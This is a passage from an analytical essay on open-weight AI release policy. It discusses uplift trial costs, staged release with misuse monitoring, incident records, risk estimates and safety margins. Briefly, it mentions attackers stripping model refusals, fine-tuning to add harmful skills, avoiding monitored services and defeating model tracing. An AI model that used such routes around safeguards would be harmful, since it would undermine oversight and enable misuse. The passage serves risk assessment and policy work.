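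Such a trial would have to be large. In Hong and colleagues' study, 6.6% of the participants without models completed the core laboratory tasks. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, each group would need about 320 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, so four groups would need about 1,280. The earlier trial spent $1.9 million on 153 people. At the same cost per person, this one would cost about $16 million.

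Testing an easier task would cost less. About 55% of participants without models succeeded in growing cells, and a trial designed to detect a rise from 55% to 70% would need about 160 people per group and cost roughly $8 million in all. But the result would be weaker evidence of whether anyone could complete a whole project.

A trial that gave hundreds of people access to a model trained for dangerous work would need harmless organisms, supervised computers, protections against copying the model and independent reviewers with the power to stop the trial. Even then, giving people this access might be hard to justify. The controls would also make the laboratory less like an attacker's.

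The trials described above report results only for groups using web search or ordinary models. A full trial would take too long to help decide whether to release the model it tested. But it would show how much a given rise in score improves people's results, and developers could cautiously apply that finding to later models.

### Watching misuse before the weights are public

Capability tests don't measure how many people will try to misuse a model. A developer can learn something about this by hosting the model online for a while before publishing the weights. Thinking Machines describes a sequence that starts with a limited group, widens to monitored public access and may eventually reach open weights. Hosted fine-tuning can be an intermediate step, and would also let a company see what harmful skills customers try to add.

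The sceptics' view of harm would gain support if few customers attempted serious misuse, or if those who did failed for reasons that access to the weights wouldn't fix. If many persisted and only filters or account closures stopped them, publishing the weights would probably increase harm. Either way, the study would undercount attempts, because careful attackers avoid monitored services and some may wait for the weights to be published.

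The developer pays for monitoring, and everyone who would benefit from the weights has to wait. Thinking Machines adds that the stages must move quickly enough that defenders' findings are still relevant. It does not say what evidence should justify the next stage or how uncertainty should affect the decision.

Developers have begun to offer access to models before publishing their weights, though sometimes only briefly. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within 11 days of the model's launch. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI gave GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Anthropic still called GLM-5.3 a major cyberattack risk in September because anyone could download and modify it. To settle more of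 the disagreement, a developer would have to publish what it saw at each stage and what would have made it stop the release.

### Better records, and a prediction to check them against

After an attack, investigators could record which model the attacker used, whether anyone had removed its refusals or trained it further, what scaffold it ran in, and, if the attack failed, at which step. If serious incidents mostly involved models as released, further training would seem to matter less to harm than is assumed in MFT tests. If copies with added skills kept appearing and outperformed the models in developers' tests, those tests would have understated eventual maximum capability. Failed attacks would be especially useful for studying bottlenecks, since they could reveal cases where people had good advice but still couldn't do the practical work.

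This study would mainly require forensic work, and there is no good estimate of how much. Tse and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice already requires providers of the riskiest openly licensed models to track and report serious incidents. Police and security companies would have to contribute too, because providers can't see how people use downloaded weights. With some effort, attackers can defeat the methods for tracing a model, so the records should state how often the model could not be identified.

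Good records would also let researchers check predictions. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major terrorist attack with AI might happen. The paper counts an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Stephen Casper, one of its authors, said in an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that he expects the attacker to use either an open-weight model or a leading closed model with poor safeguards.

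An attack using a well-protected closed model would prove this prediction wrong. But if the prediction came true, that would do little to show which position is right, because a sceptic could accept it too. It would be more useful to predict whether the attacker will have modified the model, and whether the modified version will be more capable than the developer's test found.

### What no study can settle

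Some disagreements, such as those about catastrophes too rare to count, would remain even if researchers carried out all seven designs well. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, is an attempt to estimate the yearly risk from AI capabilities. It combines six quantities, including the number of people with the means and intent to attack, their chances of success and the likelihood of an epidemic. In one scenario, more capable AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%.

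That would be a nearly sevenfold increase, but nobody could confirm it by watching for epidemics. The chance of a decade without one is 98.5% at the lower rate and about 90% at the higher. Ruling out a rate of 1% a year with 95% confidence would take about 300 years without an epidemic. Trials could improve the estimates of technical success, but estimates of how many people want to cause an epidemic would still depend largely on judgement.

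Risk models may also omit dangers that nobody thought to include. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, regard this as the central limitation of current risk analysis. They propose writing detailed scenarios and then estimating their likelihood and cost with methods from insurance. This makes the guesses easier to examine, though they accept that deep ambiguity remains.

The other disagreement is about how much caution an irreversible act deserves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model brings 12 units of benefit, and that there is a 10% chance that the weights prove dangerous and cause 100 units of harm. Releasing it now is worth 12 − 10 = 2 units on average. Waiting six months costs 3 units of benefit. If studies during that time would catch a dangerous model with probability q, and the developer would then keep it closed, waiting is worth:

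9 × (1 − 0.1q) − 10 × (1 − q) = 9.1q − 1

Waiting is the better choice if the studies have more than about a one in three chance of detecting the danger. If they can't detect it at all, waiting is worse than releasing the model immediately. A company that can withdraw its model after release has less reason to wait.

Better studies could improve the estimates of q and of the chance of danger. They can't show how many units a death should count for, whether people should accept a small risk of disaster whenever the average outcome is good, or how to treat people who would suffer the harm but get little of the benefit.

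### A safety margin in the meantime

Developers have to make decisions before most of this evidence exists. Tse and colleagues argue for a lower danger threshold for open weights, partly because developers lose control of the weights after release. Estimates of the remaining risk are also more uncertain, since they depend on whether safety training will withstand attacks that nobody has tried yet. A margin between the test score and the true danger level allows for both the loss of control and the uncertainty.

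Under their framework, developers set the size of the margin by overall judgement rather than a formula. They consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after modification, and how well society could absorb the harm. Thresholds can rise as defences improve. Releases well below the frontier need only lighter checks. A model with tolerable risk may get a restricted or staged release, and one that crosses a red line should stay closed until the developer has evaluated it again. Z.AI, which helped to write the framework, publishes leading open-weight models, so it has accepted in principle a rule that could delay its own products.

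The objection is that a safety margin set without evidence can be used to block any release. If tests can reveal danger but never prove safety, as Krueger told Canada's parliament, a cautious official can always ask for a bigger margin. This is already a practical problem. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. The company expected such assurances to become harder to give, and perhaps impossible.

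Keeping weights closed has its own risks. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) warns against restricting advanced AI to a chosen few and argues for narrow rules aimed at specific, measurable risks. On this view, too wide a safety margin could help concentrate power in a few companies, and that concentration may also be hard to reverse.

The objection is strong if nobody has to justify the margin, but weaker if the margin is based on measured gains. In the hypothetical retest, the danger threshold was 50% and the model gained 12 points in 18 months. A developer that had seen earlier models gain that much could refuse to release any model that scored above 38% in its MFT test. The model in the example scored 40%, so it would narrowly fail. A sceptic could then argue for a smaller margin by showing that recent models had gained less, or that attackers could already download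 a better model. Without such measurements, a temporary margin could expire on a fixed date unless new evidence supported it.

The right margin may also differ between dangers. *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that people should press for action in advance only when waiting for the first warning event would be too late, and that criminal hacking with open weights doesn't meet that condition. This reasonably supports a narrower margin in cybersecurity, where small attacks usually come before very large ones and defenders can respond. The argument is less convincing for biology, where the first clear warning could be an epidemic. Even in cybersecurity, a warning can change only later releases, because attackers will already have the weights used in the attack.
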